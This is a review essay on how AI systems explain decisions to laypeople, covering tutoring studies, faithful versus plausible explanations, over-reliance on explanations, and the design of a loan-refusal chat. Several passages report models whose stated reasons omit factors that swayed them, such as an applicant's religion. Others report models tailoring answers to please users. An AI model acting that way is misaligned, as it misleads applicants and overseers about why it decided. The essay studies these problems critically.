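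An explainer usually has to infer what the listener knows from the conversation. In *Hey Chat, Can You Teach Me?*, Tio, Sinha and Varakantham (2026) tested whether language models can do this over sessions of up to 100 turns. Leading models did poorly when they had to plan the lessons, hold the conversation and track the student at the same time. They did better when a small separate program chose the topic and the language model only taught it and judged the replies. SNAPE-PM divides the work in a similar way. However, the students in Tio, Sinha and Varakantham's study were all simulated, and the small program had trained on students who could make no progress on a topic until they had mastered everything it depended on. Real people don't learn in such a strict order.

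Few studies connect monitoring to learning in real people. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) reviews 88 studies of tutors based on language models. In 20, the tutor explicitly estimated what the learner knew, and in 14 it used that estimate to decide what to do. Ten studies measured human learning, and only one of those tested whether the learning lasted or transferred to new material. Adak and colleagues conclude that these tutors can teach, but the benefit depends on how the tutor structures its help and whether the learner engages with it.

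Neagu and colleagues analysed 9,490 chats and found that students using chatbots in real courses frequently ignored the guiding questions and pursued their own goals, which they could do without seeming rude. This isn't always bad for them, since a student who wants to check one fact has good reason to ignore a series of hints. A tutor that keeps offering hints in that case isn't responding to what the student wants.

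A tutor that waits for questions may have little to monitor. Asher and colleagues describe a two-year trial of Khanmigo, the AI tutor of the education charity Khan Academy, in 18 middle schools. The median student used it in only 17 per cent of the sessions in which they made mistakes, and the gains in test scores were small. Asher and colleagues avoided this problem by having their own tutor start a chat after every attempt. But they paid their participants to finish a 20-minute session, whereas most people who want something explained can close the window.

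## How far do findings about games and devices carry over to AI systems?

The programs and language models described so far explained a board game, black holes or an equation for a fence. If they got something wrong, somebody could look up the right answer. A loan applicant who asks an AI system why it turned her down usually has nothing to check its answer against.

### What changes when the subject is an AI system

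A person can learn every rule of Quarto! and settle any doubt with the rulebook, and SNAPE-PM could draw on a list of facts about the game that its designers had written for it. A trained model has no rulebook. Its developers set up the training, but its ways of solving problems emerge from the data. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) says that Claude's developers don't understand how their models do most of what they do. An explainer can still outline a model's Architecture, including what data it learned from and what kind of calculation it performs, but perhaps nobody knows which part of the model produced a particular decision.

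An AI system may also have to explain itself. Jonas is separate from the valve, so he can turn it and watch what happens. A chatbot that explains its own decision uses the same process that produced it. The position paper *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites an argument by Sarkar that this process has no access to information about how it reached the result. The paper adds that asking for an explanation may change the decision, since models' accuracy can shift when they have to give one, whereas asking Jonas about the valve doesn't change the temperature at which it shuts off.

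People don't always explain their own behaviour accurately either. But the Quarto! explainers were explaining a game, so a mistake about their own motives would not have harmed the explanation.

People affected by a decision also ask different questions than people learning a game do. They may want to know whether the decision was fair, how to challenge it, or what to change before they apply again. *Information That Matters* (2024), a study of people affected by algorithmic decisions, found that participants who thought a system was risky wanted to know why an organisation had deployed it, which is a question about Relevance. Those who saw little risk asked how it operated, which is a question about Architecture. The two-to-one ratio of Architecture to Relevance in explanations of Quarto! is therefore a poor guide to what a worried applicant needs to hear.

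Errors in explaining AI systems also do more harm and take longer to discover. People explaining Quarto! could leave some details for players to learn during the first game, because a player who has misunderstood a rule will find out within minutes. A loan applicant can't submit fifty applications to see how the system behaves. If the explanation for a refusal is wrong, she may spend a year paying off a debt that didn't affect the decision.

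### Purposes without visible parts

People explaining Quarto! mostly began with the board and pieces, but an AI system has few parts that a layperson can see. In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, Gyevnar, Droop and colleagues (2025) had 54 people write about a blue car in short animated traffic scenes. In one scene, a building blocks the view at a right turn, so the car slows, then stops for two pedestrians. Half the writers read that the car was a "self-driving car", and the other half only that it was a "car".

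The writers first learned where the car was going, then described what it did. They then answered three more prompts, explaining why the car took these actions over others to reach its goal (purpose), how the scene influenced the car (mechanism), and what changes to the scene would make it act differently (counterfactual).

38 per cent of the descriptions referred to a goal, for instance by saying that the car waited to let people cross, although the instruction asked only for the car's actions. Knowing the destination may have encouraged this. Still, it suggests that people start with the parts only when they know them. Someone watching a car from above can't say how it detects pedestrians but can easily guess why it stopped.

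Another 382 people rated the answers to the three prompts. They preferred answers about purpose and mechanism to counterfactual ones, by small and almost equal margins (coefficients of 0.09 and 0.10). It made no difference whether the writer had been told that the car drove itself. Gyevnar and colleagues emphasise that people rated an answer more highly the more it seemed to refer to the car's goals, and that this predicted the ratings better than any other feature. However, satisfaction correlated about as strongly with references to the road layout or traffic laws (0.32) as with references to goals (0.31), and goals were the stronger predictor only when the researchers analysed all the features together.

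The counterfactual answers may have scored badly because participants were prompted for changes to the scene rather than for an explanation. Gyevnar and colleagues cite an experiment by Celar and Byrne in which people preferred counterfactuals about a much simpler algorithm, which judged whether someone was over the alcohol limit for driving. People were more satisfied when told how much less the person would have had to drink than when told what had put them over the limit.

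The cars in the traffic scenes were animations, so there was no driving software that an explanation could describe correctly or incorrectly. The study shows which explanations people like to hear about an autonomous car but, as Gyevnar and colleagues acknowledge, it does not show whether these explanations help anyone predict what the car will do.

### Accurate numbers that nobody could read

*The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which the AI did have a mechanism, and one of the explanations came directly from it. Participants watched videos of three robots crossing a field of boulders and a river of lava to fetch food for stranded astronauts. All three robots took the same steps. One gave reasons in ordinary sentences, one only announced its moves ("I will move right"), and one displayed unlabelled numbers. The numbers were Q-values, the program's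 estimates of how good each available action was, and they determined what all three robots did.

The participants were 96 students on an AI course and 83 people with no AI background. Both groups found the robot with numbers the hardest to understand, but the students ranked it as more intelligent than the robot that announced its moves (p = .011). Some students assumed that the numbers came from an algorithm and thought they could use them to fix faults, though the numbers (Q-values) don't show why one action is better than another. The other group ranked no robot as clearly more intelligent, but some people in it took their own confusion as a sign of the robot's intelligence, including one who judged it intelligent "because I could not understand" its output.

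Overall, participants preferred the robot that gave reasons. A separate language program wrote its sentences, producing the kind of reasons a person might have given for the same moves. Participants thus chose reasons written to sound human over the numbers that had determined the moves. This was sensible, since unlabelled numbers are useless to almost everyone. But their ranking can't show whether the popular reasons were true, and they never had to act on what the robots told them.

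### Plausible and faithful explanations

Researchers call an explanation plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects the process that produced the result. *State over Tokens* (2025) applies this distinction to reasoning text, the working that many language models write before they answer. The text may describe a valid route to the right answer that differs from the one the model took.

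Plausible but unfaithful explanations can be harmless for a while. Suppose Jonas told Mara that a tiny electric thermometer closes the valve. She would still correctly leave the valve on 3, and the mistake would matter only when it stuck and she looked for a battery it doesn't have.

To test whether a model's stated reasons are faithful, researchers can change one detail of a case, see whether the decision changes, and check whether the reasons mention that detail. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) applied this test on a large scale to seven models that judged job, loan and university applications. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 read pairs of loan applications with the same finances but different information about the applicant's religion. It approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. Where the decision changed, the model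 cited religion as a factor only 12.4 per cent of the time. In one pair, its reasoning treated the applicant's debts as insurmountable in the rejected application but as outweighed by creditworthiness in the approved one.

All seven models had at least one influence of this kind. However, another language model wrote the altered applications and may sometimes have changed more than the intended detail. The researchers were looking for omissions and discarded any factor that a model cited in more than 30 per cent of the decisions that changed, so their results show that models leave out real influences, but not how often. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

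### The evidence in favour of models' explanations

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, looked at whether explanations help anyone predict what a model will do. They gave 18 models short cases, such as a patient who might have heart disease, and collected an answer and an explanation for each. Five other models then predicted what the first model would answer about a slightly different patient, once without seeing the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation provides:

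gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if the predictions are right 70 per cent of the time without the explanation and 79 per cent with it, the gain is 0.09/0.30, or 30 per cent. The 18 models had gains of between 11 and 37 per cent. Explanations written by a different model that had given the same answer helped less, even when that model was stronger. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some knowledge of themselves that an outside observer lacks. This also gives designers a reason to be cautious about using a second AI system to explain the first, at least if the second has access only to the first one's answers.

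However, 5 to 15 per cent of the explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it carried straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to carry on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

These findings are compatible with those of Arcuschin and colleagues. When a model explains why it refused an application, it may correctly name income and debt, which decide most applications, but leave out a detail that decides a few close ones. That explanation would help someone who wants to predict the model's decisions in general. It would be inadequate for an applicant whose case was close, and she may have the best grounds for contesting the decision.

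Some evidence suggests that explanations improve as models grow. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tested whether models could edit a text so that their own prediction about it would change. The success rate rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. Larger models' explanations also overlapped more with the reasons people gave, so an explanation can become more human-like and more faithful at the same time. But size may not be enough. Mayne and colleagues found steady improvement with size in one family of models and an upward trend in another, but no clear pattern among the proprietary models.

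### Acting on the reason a model gives

An applicant who is told that her file lacks proof of income will probably send it. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tested whether supplying what a model says is missing changes its choice. Small open models picked an answer from several candidates and named something that a rejected candidate's profile lacked. In one case, Llama 3.1 8B ruled out a film because the profile didn't mention the director's death. The model switched to that film when Rastogi added a sentence giving a date of death, but not when he added an irrelevant sentence of similar length.

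In one set of the experiment's tests, with three models, adding the missing fact changed the choice more often than adding an irrelevant sentence did (odds ratio 3.57). Another set, with three other models, did not confirm this. The strongest effect depended on which profile was changed, regardless of the stated reason. Even an irrelevant sentence made more difference in the profile the model had criticised than in one it hadn't mentioned.

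About 32 per cent of the specific complaints were false, because the profile contained the fact reported as missing. An applicant who received such a reason might send a document already in her file. These were small models answering trivia questions, so the percentage may be quite different for a system that assesses loans. But the method would work there too, without access to the inside of the model.

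### Whether people can tell

Even faithful reasoning text would help only if readers understood it. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) deleted one sentence at a time from models' reasoning about simple arithmetic problems and had the model write a later sentence again. They then showed 80 people four of the earlier sentences and asked which one, when deleted, had changed the later sentence. People were right 29 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing.

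In a problem about a runner, the sentence "Each sprint is 60 meters" depended on the remark "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", not on the earlier sentence that gave the distance. This is a severe test, because without the remark the model began to consider what it should find first, and it may have reached the same fact a sentence or two later. So people may follow the overall argument better than 29 per cent suggests, but they clearly can't tell which sentences the model's next words depend on.

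Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied people who, like the loan applicant, couldn't check the answer themselves. High-school graduates judged whether an AI system had correctly solved eight hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Half the answers were wrong, and participants earned a bonus for each correct judgement. The table's figures for wrong answers are calculated from the paper's accuracy rates.

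| What people saw with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 61% | 53% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| An argument that the answer was right | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, seeing the full reasoning or a one-sided argument raised people's acceptance of correct answers by about 15 points and of wrong answers by only 2 to 5. With 25 people in each group, the differences for wrong answers could easily be due to chance. The explanations seem to have made people a little better at judging the answers, but those who saw the full reasoning still accepted more than half of the wrong ones. Palod and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion than these figures support, that reasoning text and one-sided arguments persuade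 people whether or not the answer is right.

People can feel informed and still misunderstand. In *Information That Matters*, participants became more confident after an explanation but had trouble assessing their own understanding, much like people who overestimate how well they understand a zip.

### Should AI systems copy human explainers?

Gyevnar and colleagues think AI explanations should fit the way people already think. People make sense of a complicated system by asking what it is trying to do, and they may not understand an explanation in other terms. Goals also help people predict behaviour, since a car driving to an address will still head there if a road is closed. Gyevnar and colleagues argue that a bank's customer may be entitled to hear how a refusal serves the bank's financial goals, as well as how much each input affected the decision. The job seeker in Rohlfing and colleagues'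 example likewise needed to know whose goal the system's advice served.

But such language can mislead. Gyevnar and colleagues warn that a company could describe its car as if it had made a human choice to draw attention away from the people who designed it. Designers could also do this accidentally by writing that the car "wanted to avoid the pedestrian".

The broader objection is that people's habits of explanation include faults. A loan officer swayed by an applicant's religion, for example, might also talk only about debt. But when a bank replaces many officers with one model, the same omission can recur in every branch. Overconfidence may also do more harm in a model. Jonas might hesitate when he gets to the part of the valve he doesn't understand, and Mara would notice. But Palod and colleagues point out that a language model's false statements are often as fluent as its true ones.

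Much of this dispute comes from conflating the explainer's need to find out what the listener understands and wants with the need to have something true to tell her. The Quarto! studies are mainly about the listener, and much of what they found should carry over, because she may nod without understanding or not know what to ask whether a person or a program is explaining. But the explanations in these studies could largely be assumed true, since anyone could learn the rules, so the studies offer no guidance for an explainer whose account may be false.

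The two parts can also interfere with each other, because an explainer who knows what a listener wants can use that knowledge to please her. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models evidence of a user's views and then asked about a related issue, such as a county vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The answers agreed with the user in 43 to 58 per cent of cases. Each question had two sides, so this figure alone doesn't show that the models were tailoring their answers to please the user.

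When their answers matched the user's views, all 15 models were more likely to write in their reasoning that they had decided to tailor the answer if those views appeared in the user's own message than if they came from a tool, such as one that retrieves the user's emails. The gap ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points across models. An assistant that reads someone's emails to judge how much she knows about mortgages will also learn what she hopes to hear about her own, and its reasoning may not show which of the two shaped the answer.

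## What should the designer of an AI explanation do differently?

A program that tailors its answers can end up pleasing the listener, but giving everyone the same printout also has problems. In an invented example, Mara earns €2,500 a month and applies online for a loan of €12,000 over three years. A trained model refuses her. When she clicks "Why?", a chat window lists five factors and how far each pushed the model towards refusal (−) or approval (+): monthly debt payments (−34), repayments on the new loan (−21), savings (−6), income (+12) and payment history (+15). The chat ends there. Static formats like this still dominate research on explaining AI to users, according to *Explanations as Dialogues* (2026).

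Even if every number in the list is right, Mara has to guess what to do next. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) separates two questions a refused applicant might ask: which factors led to the refusal, and how to improve their chances next time. The list covers only the first. Mara sees that her payment history counts in her favour and decides to pay every bill on time until June, then apply again. But she has never missed a payment, so this would change almost nothing.

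For *Explanation Navigator* (2026), Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi interviewed nine people about a model that scores applications for a higher credit-card limit. The participants mostly understood the information in an explanation, but when they needed something it didn't include, they often relied on their own assumptions without noticing. For example, some looked at a curve showing how the score would change with one factor and took its shape as evidence of how important that factor was.

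### The same refusal, redesigned

The redesigned window first shows the decision and three things Mara can do: change the loan, ask an employee to review the refusal, or ask what counted against her. She types that she has never missed a payment. The program replies that this helped her application, but she already pays €700 a month on other debts. The new loan would add €365, bringing the total to 43 per cent of her income.

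The program has also rerun the model on altered applications. The model approves the loan if Mara repays it over five years, at €232 a month, though she would pay about €780 more in total. It also approves the original loan if she first pays off her credit card, which costs her €100 a month. The program then asks her what she thinks would happen if she changed nothing, paid her bills on time and applied again in June.

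The table grades the ideas behind this version. "Tested on AI" means people tried an idea in explanations of an AI system's output, whether or not it helped. "Other subjects" include games, devices, helpdesk questions and school mathematics.

| Recommendation | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Link each factor to what the user can do about it | Tested only on other subjects | Longer explanations |
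| Open with what the decision means for the user | Conjecture | Users may never reach the reasons |
| Let the user interrupt and ask | Tested on AI, with mixed results | Time and over-reliance |
| Say what an explanation can't show | Tested on AI, with a benefit | More to read |
| Offer ready-made questions | Tested on AI, but not against another format | Too much information |
| Keep a record of the user's knowledge | Tested only on other subjects | Privacy, and harm if the record is wrong |
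| Keep a record of the user's interests | Conjecture | Privacy and flattery |
| Follow rules for starting, continuing and stopping | Conjecture | Holding people who want to leave |
| Ask what the user would do | Tested only on other subjects | Time |

### Factors she can act on

The evidence that linking helps people act comes mainly from studies of a board game and a control panel. Researchers studying AI systems have mostly asked which explanations seem useful. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) cites studies in which people found it more useful to hear what would have changed the outcome than which factors mattered, especially after an unfavourable decision. But it also cites evidence that telling people what would have changed the outcome can be worse than listing the factors if the explanation doesn't fit the person's needs.

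*Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) cites an argument by Karimi and colleagues that explanations of what would have changed the outcome tell people where they need to get to but not how to get there. Mara could lower her monthly payments by moving her card debt to a new long-term loan, but if the model also counts recent borrowing against applicants, she might gain nothing. Rerunning the model with only her monthly payments changed won't reveal this, so a program that recommends a step has to account for what else the step would change.

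The five-year term is a safer suggestion because the bank can offer it today. By June, the bank may have retrained the model, which would make the current model's result unreliable.

People don't always choose the smallest change to an application. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) reports a pilot survey with 20 refused loan applications and two possible remedies for each. Participants chose the remedy that was closer by a weighted measure of distance in only 36 per cent of cases, while random choice would have matched the measure in half. Participants also differed in their priorities, with one ranking credit score second among five things to change and another ranking it last.

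A program can ask people what they are able to change. One study cited in *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* found that people benefited more from saying which factors they could not change, or setting limits on the changes, than from ranking the factors. If Mara needs her car for work, the program should have that information before it suggests selling the car to pay off the car loan.

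### Opening with what the decision means

Mara's new window starts with Relevance, whereas people usually start an explanation of Quarto! with its Architecture. Terfloth and colleagues tentatively recommended this order in 2026, advising designers to explain first what a decision means for the user and what actions are available, and to give details such as factor weights afterwards. They had noticed that listeners who had heard about Relevance then talked about more than the parts and rules.

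They did not test the effect of order, because no two groups heard the same content in different orders. Their data also give little reason to think that Relevance has to come early. Explainers in the linked group mostly began with Architecture, yet their listeners divided their talk between the topics in almost the same way as listeners in the Relevance group. Relevance in a board game is also mostly about strategy, which has little in common with being refused a loan.

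The practical case for this opening is stronger. Mara has come to the window with a problem to solve, and she may read only the first message. The advice also fits the American studies in which adults wanted to hear what a machine is for before how it works, though those studies were not about AI decisions. An opening full of options could distract her from asking whether the refusal was justified, so one of the options should be a review.

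### What happened when people could ask

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) also used loans to compare fixed and conversational explanations. In the trial, 306 people judged ten loan applications, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right 70 per cent of the time. One group saw only the advice. The others saw the advice and could get the same five kinds of explanation through a dashboard, one of two scripted chats, or an open-ended chat with GPT-4. One of the scripted chats also compared the AI's reasons with the participant's own.

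| Group | Average time | Final decisions correct | Kept a correct first answer when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 22 minutes | 62% | 57% |
| Dashboard | 34 minutes | 65% | 29% |
| Scripted chat | 52 minutes | 67% | 23% |
| Scripted chat using the person's own reasons | 45 minutes | 64% | 26% |
| Free chat | 62 minutes | 63% | 11% |

The differences in accuracy were not significant, but every kind of explanation made people more likely to abandon a correct answer for a wrong one. This over-reliance was significantly worse with the free chat than with the dashboard. The free-chat group also had the poorest understanding of which factors the AI had relied on. But explanations did help, since people using the ordinary scripted chat switched to correct advice more often (60 per cent) than those who saw only the advice (35 per cent).

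He and colleagues conclude that the explanations worked as "persuasive technology". They also say in their abstract that chat gave people a better understanding than the dashboard, but their tests found no significant improvement. They added the free chat later, without preregistering it, so that result in particular needs repeating.

These participants judged strangers' applications, whereas Mara is reading about her own. For her, over-reliance would mean accepting a refusal she had good grounds to challenge. The trial doesn't show whether a fluent chat would make that more likely, but it gives designers a reason to check.

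A smaller trial found no difference between chat and written help. In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026), Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues asked 42 people to predict bike rentals using a model deliberately trained on too little data. Everyone saw charts of the model's reasoning. Half could also ask a chat assistant about the charts, and half could read a fixed set of questions and answers. The chat group answered 50 per cent of the questions about the model correctly, and the other group 47 per cent. Both groups were about equally bad at identifying the model's weak spots (34 and 31 per cent).

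Kruschel and colleagues don't expect a much larger sample to change this. That seems too confident, because with about 21 people in each group, the result is consistent with chat improving understanding by more than half a standard deviation, or with chat reducing it somewhat. They also suspect that participants used the chat too little for it to help.

The quality of a chat can matter too. *SimXAI* (2026) replaced the conversational part of an older explanation chatbot, TalkToModel. Across 30 sessions, people using the new version answered more questions correctly and spent less time chatting, and 80 per cent preferred it. The study compared two chatbots, so it can't show that chat is better than a list.

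Designers may be able to use both formats together. In *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (2026), Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla gave five people with healthcare backgrounds the same explanations of a heart-disease model through a chat and a dashboard. The participants found the chat easier to start with, but the dashboard let them see information about one patient and about the whole model together. All three people interviewed afterwards wanted a combination. The study is too small to settle the matter, but Mara's window could easily keep a summary of the decision next to the chat.

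The most encouraging result came from teaching people the limits of an explanation. Xuan and colleagues first gave nine interviewees more explanations, through a dashboard and an ordinary chat, but this did not reliably correct their mistakes. They then built a chat that tells people when an explanation can't support their conclusion, says why, and offers one that can answer their question. In an online study with 316 people, this chat significantly improved participants' ability to recognise unsupported conclusions.

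If Mara asks whether a longer payment history would get her the loan, this kind of chat would explain that the list shows what affected this decision, not how a change would affect the result. It would then rerun the model with a longer history. The study measured whether people recognised mistaken conclusions, so it doesn't show that they would make better decisions about their own applications.

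### Questions to choose from

An empty text box is most useful to people who already know what to ask. In *Better Together?*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2026) offered people 36 ready-made questions, printed with short answers on separate sheets, about a system designed to predict job-seekers' chances of employment in Austria. The system never went into live use. The questions covered its data, how it works, how staff would use it, and why the employment agency wanted it. Participants could ask for two further levels of detail.

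Twelve people worked alone and 31 worked in eight groups. They had to determine, for example, which category a fictional job-seeker would fall into and whether he could appeal. By the published scores, people working alone got an average of 3.2 out of 4 tasks right, and group members averaged 2.2. People working alone often calculated the job-seeker's exact score, which no group did. But they had five more minutes, and more of them had been to university.

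Groups also helped because members explained things to each other and compared experiences. In one group, a member's discovery about how the system weighted men and women helped change three votes on whether to introduce it. These exchanges worked best when people knew and trusted one another. But in another group, one member voted for the system only to reach an agreement.

The two groups of job-seekers had the most trouble, which is worrying because the system would have judged people like them. One participant compared the text to letters from a court: "I understand every single word, but I don't understand the context." Dividing the information into levels also hid some of it. One group didn't find the exact weights it needed because they were a level further down.

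Mara's window could offer questions such as "Can I correct my data?" and "Who can review this?" in plain language. It could also let her share the explanation with a partner or a debt adviser. Schmude and colleagues did not compare their questions with an ordinary leaflet, so we can't tell from their study how much the format helped.

### When to start, continue and stop

Schaffer and colleagues interviewed nine people who had explained Quarto!, then suggested when an AI system should start an explanation, continue it, change perspective, explain something again or stop. The table applies their suggestions to Mara's chat.

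| Step | Condition | In Mara's chat |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Interest is high and knowledge is low | She asks why the bank refused her |
| Continue | She doesn't know enough yet, or expresses an interest | She knows that her debts counted, but asks about her payment history |
| Change perspective | Her interests change | She asks whether to apply again, so the program turns from how the model works to her options |
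| Re-explain | Her interests stay the same, but her knowledge stops growing | She still expects approval in June, so the program shows that her payments would again come to €1,065 a month |
| Stop | She knows enough and expresses no further interest | She picks the five-year term, can say why it would work, and has no more questions |

Nobody has tested these rules, and they don't define "enough". Mara can't play a practice round to fill gaps in the explanation, as a new Quarto! player can, so what counts as enough should depend on what she has to decide. She knows enough when she can choose a next step, say what it would require of her, and ask for a review if something looks wrong.

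The rules also provide no way to end an explanation when someone loses interest but still knows little. An explanation would not start for someone in that state, but one already under way continues until she knows enough. A designer should add a rule that lets Mara leave at any point and come back later.

Many people will want to stop partway through an explanation or skip it entirely. In *Explainable AI for Daily Scenarios from End-Users' Perspective*, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that people do not readily accept explanations in everyday AI applications, and argue that designers should support the choice not to use them. *A qualitative field study on explainable AI for lay users* (2024), about a tool that helped people spot AI cyberattacks, concludes that researchers may overestimate how willing or able laypeople are to engage with explanations. Its participants still wanted to understand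 the AI systems that affect them.

When people do read an explanation, they may care most about being able to follow it. The 87 people in *"Good" XAI Design* valued comprehensibility above other qualities. AI-ALOE, a research institute for adult learning, reports in a summary that contrastive explanations, which Miller recommended, often had negative effects. Telling Mara what would have changed the decision is one such explanation. It is probably more useful to a person refused a loan than to someone using an everyday app, but the finding is a reason to keep it short and optional.

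### What the program should remember

To follow these rules, the program needs a record of what Mara knows and wants, what she can't change, and what she mistakenly believes, such as her idea about June. Mara should be able to see and correct this record, because wrong estimates of a layperson's knowledge harmed learning in the helpdesk experiments.

A bank could misuse such a record. Mara might mention an illness while explaining why her savings are low, and the bank could hold it against her next time. Keeping the record out of lending decisions, and deleting it when she no longer needs it, would reduce that risk.

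Barbu and colleagues built a partial safeguard into their heart-disease chat. An outside language model receives the user's question and chooses which analysis to run. The hospital's server runs it and puts the results into prewritten text, without sending the results to the language model. In Mara's case, this would keep her financial file from the company that provides the model, but the company would still receive anything she typed about her illness.

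The design could also limit flattery. A program that knows Mara hopes to hear that she came close could emphasise whatever suggests she did. A language model that never sees the results can't reword them to please her, though it could still flatter her in the text around them. It also can't adapt its wording to what the results show. The record could sensibly influence the order and level of detail, but never the reasons given for the refusal.

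### Checking what people can do

A bank that only asked applicants whether they liked the chat could easily conclude that it had helped them when it hadn't. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* warns that having a say can by itself make people see a process as fairer. Mara might feel better treated after ten minutes of conversation and still be no closer to getting a loan.

Ratings of understanding have a similar weakness. In the Austrian study, 20 of the 43 participants rated their understanding the same before and after using the explanations. Schmude and colleagues think people judged themselves against their sense of how much there was to know, which had grown. One participant said her understanding was still "good" but much better informed.

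Terfloth and colleagues recommend testing whether explanations help users make informed decisions. For the loan chat, designers could show people several altered applications and ask which ones the model would approve, then ask what they would do next. Some of the applications should contain a mistake, such as listing a debt as unpaid when the applicant has already paid it off. The right step is to have the record corrected, but someone who has only learned how to satisfy the model might ask for a smaller loan instead.
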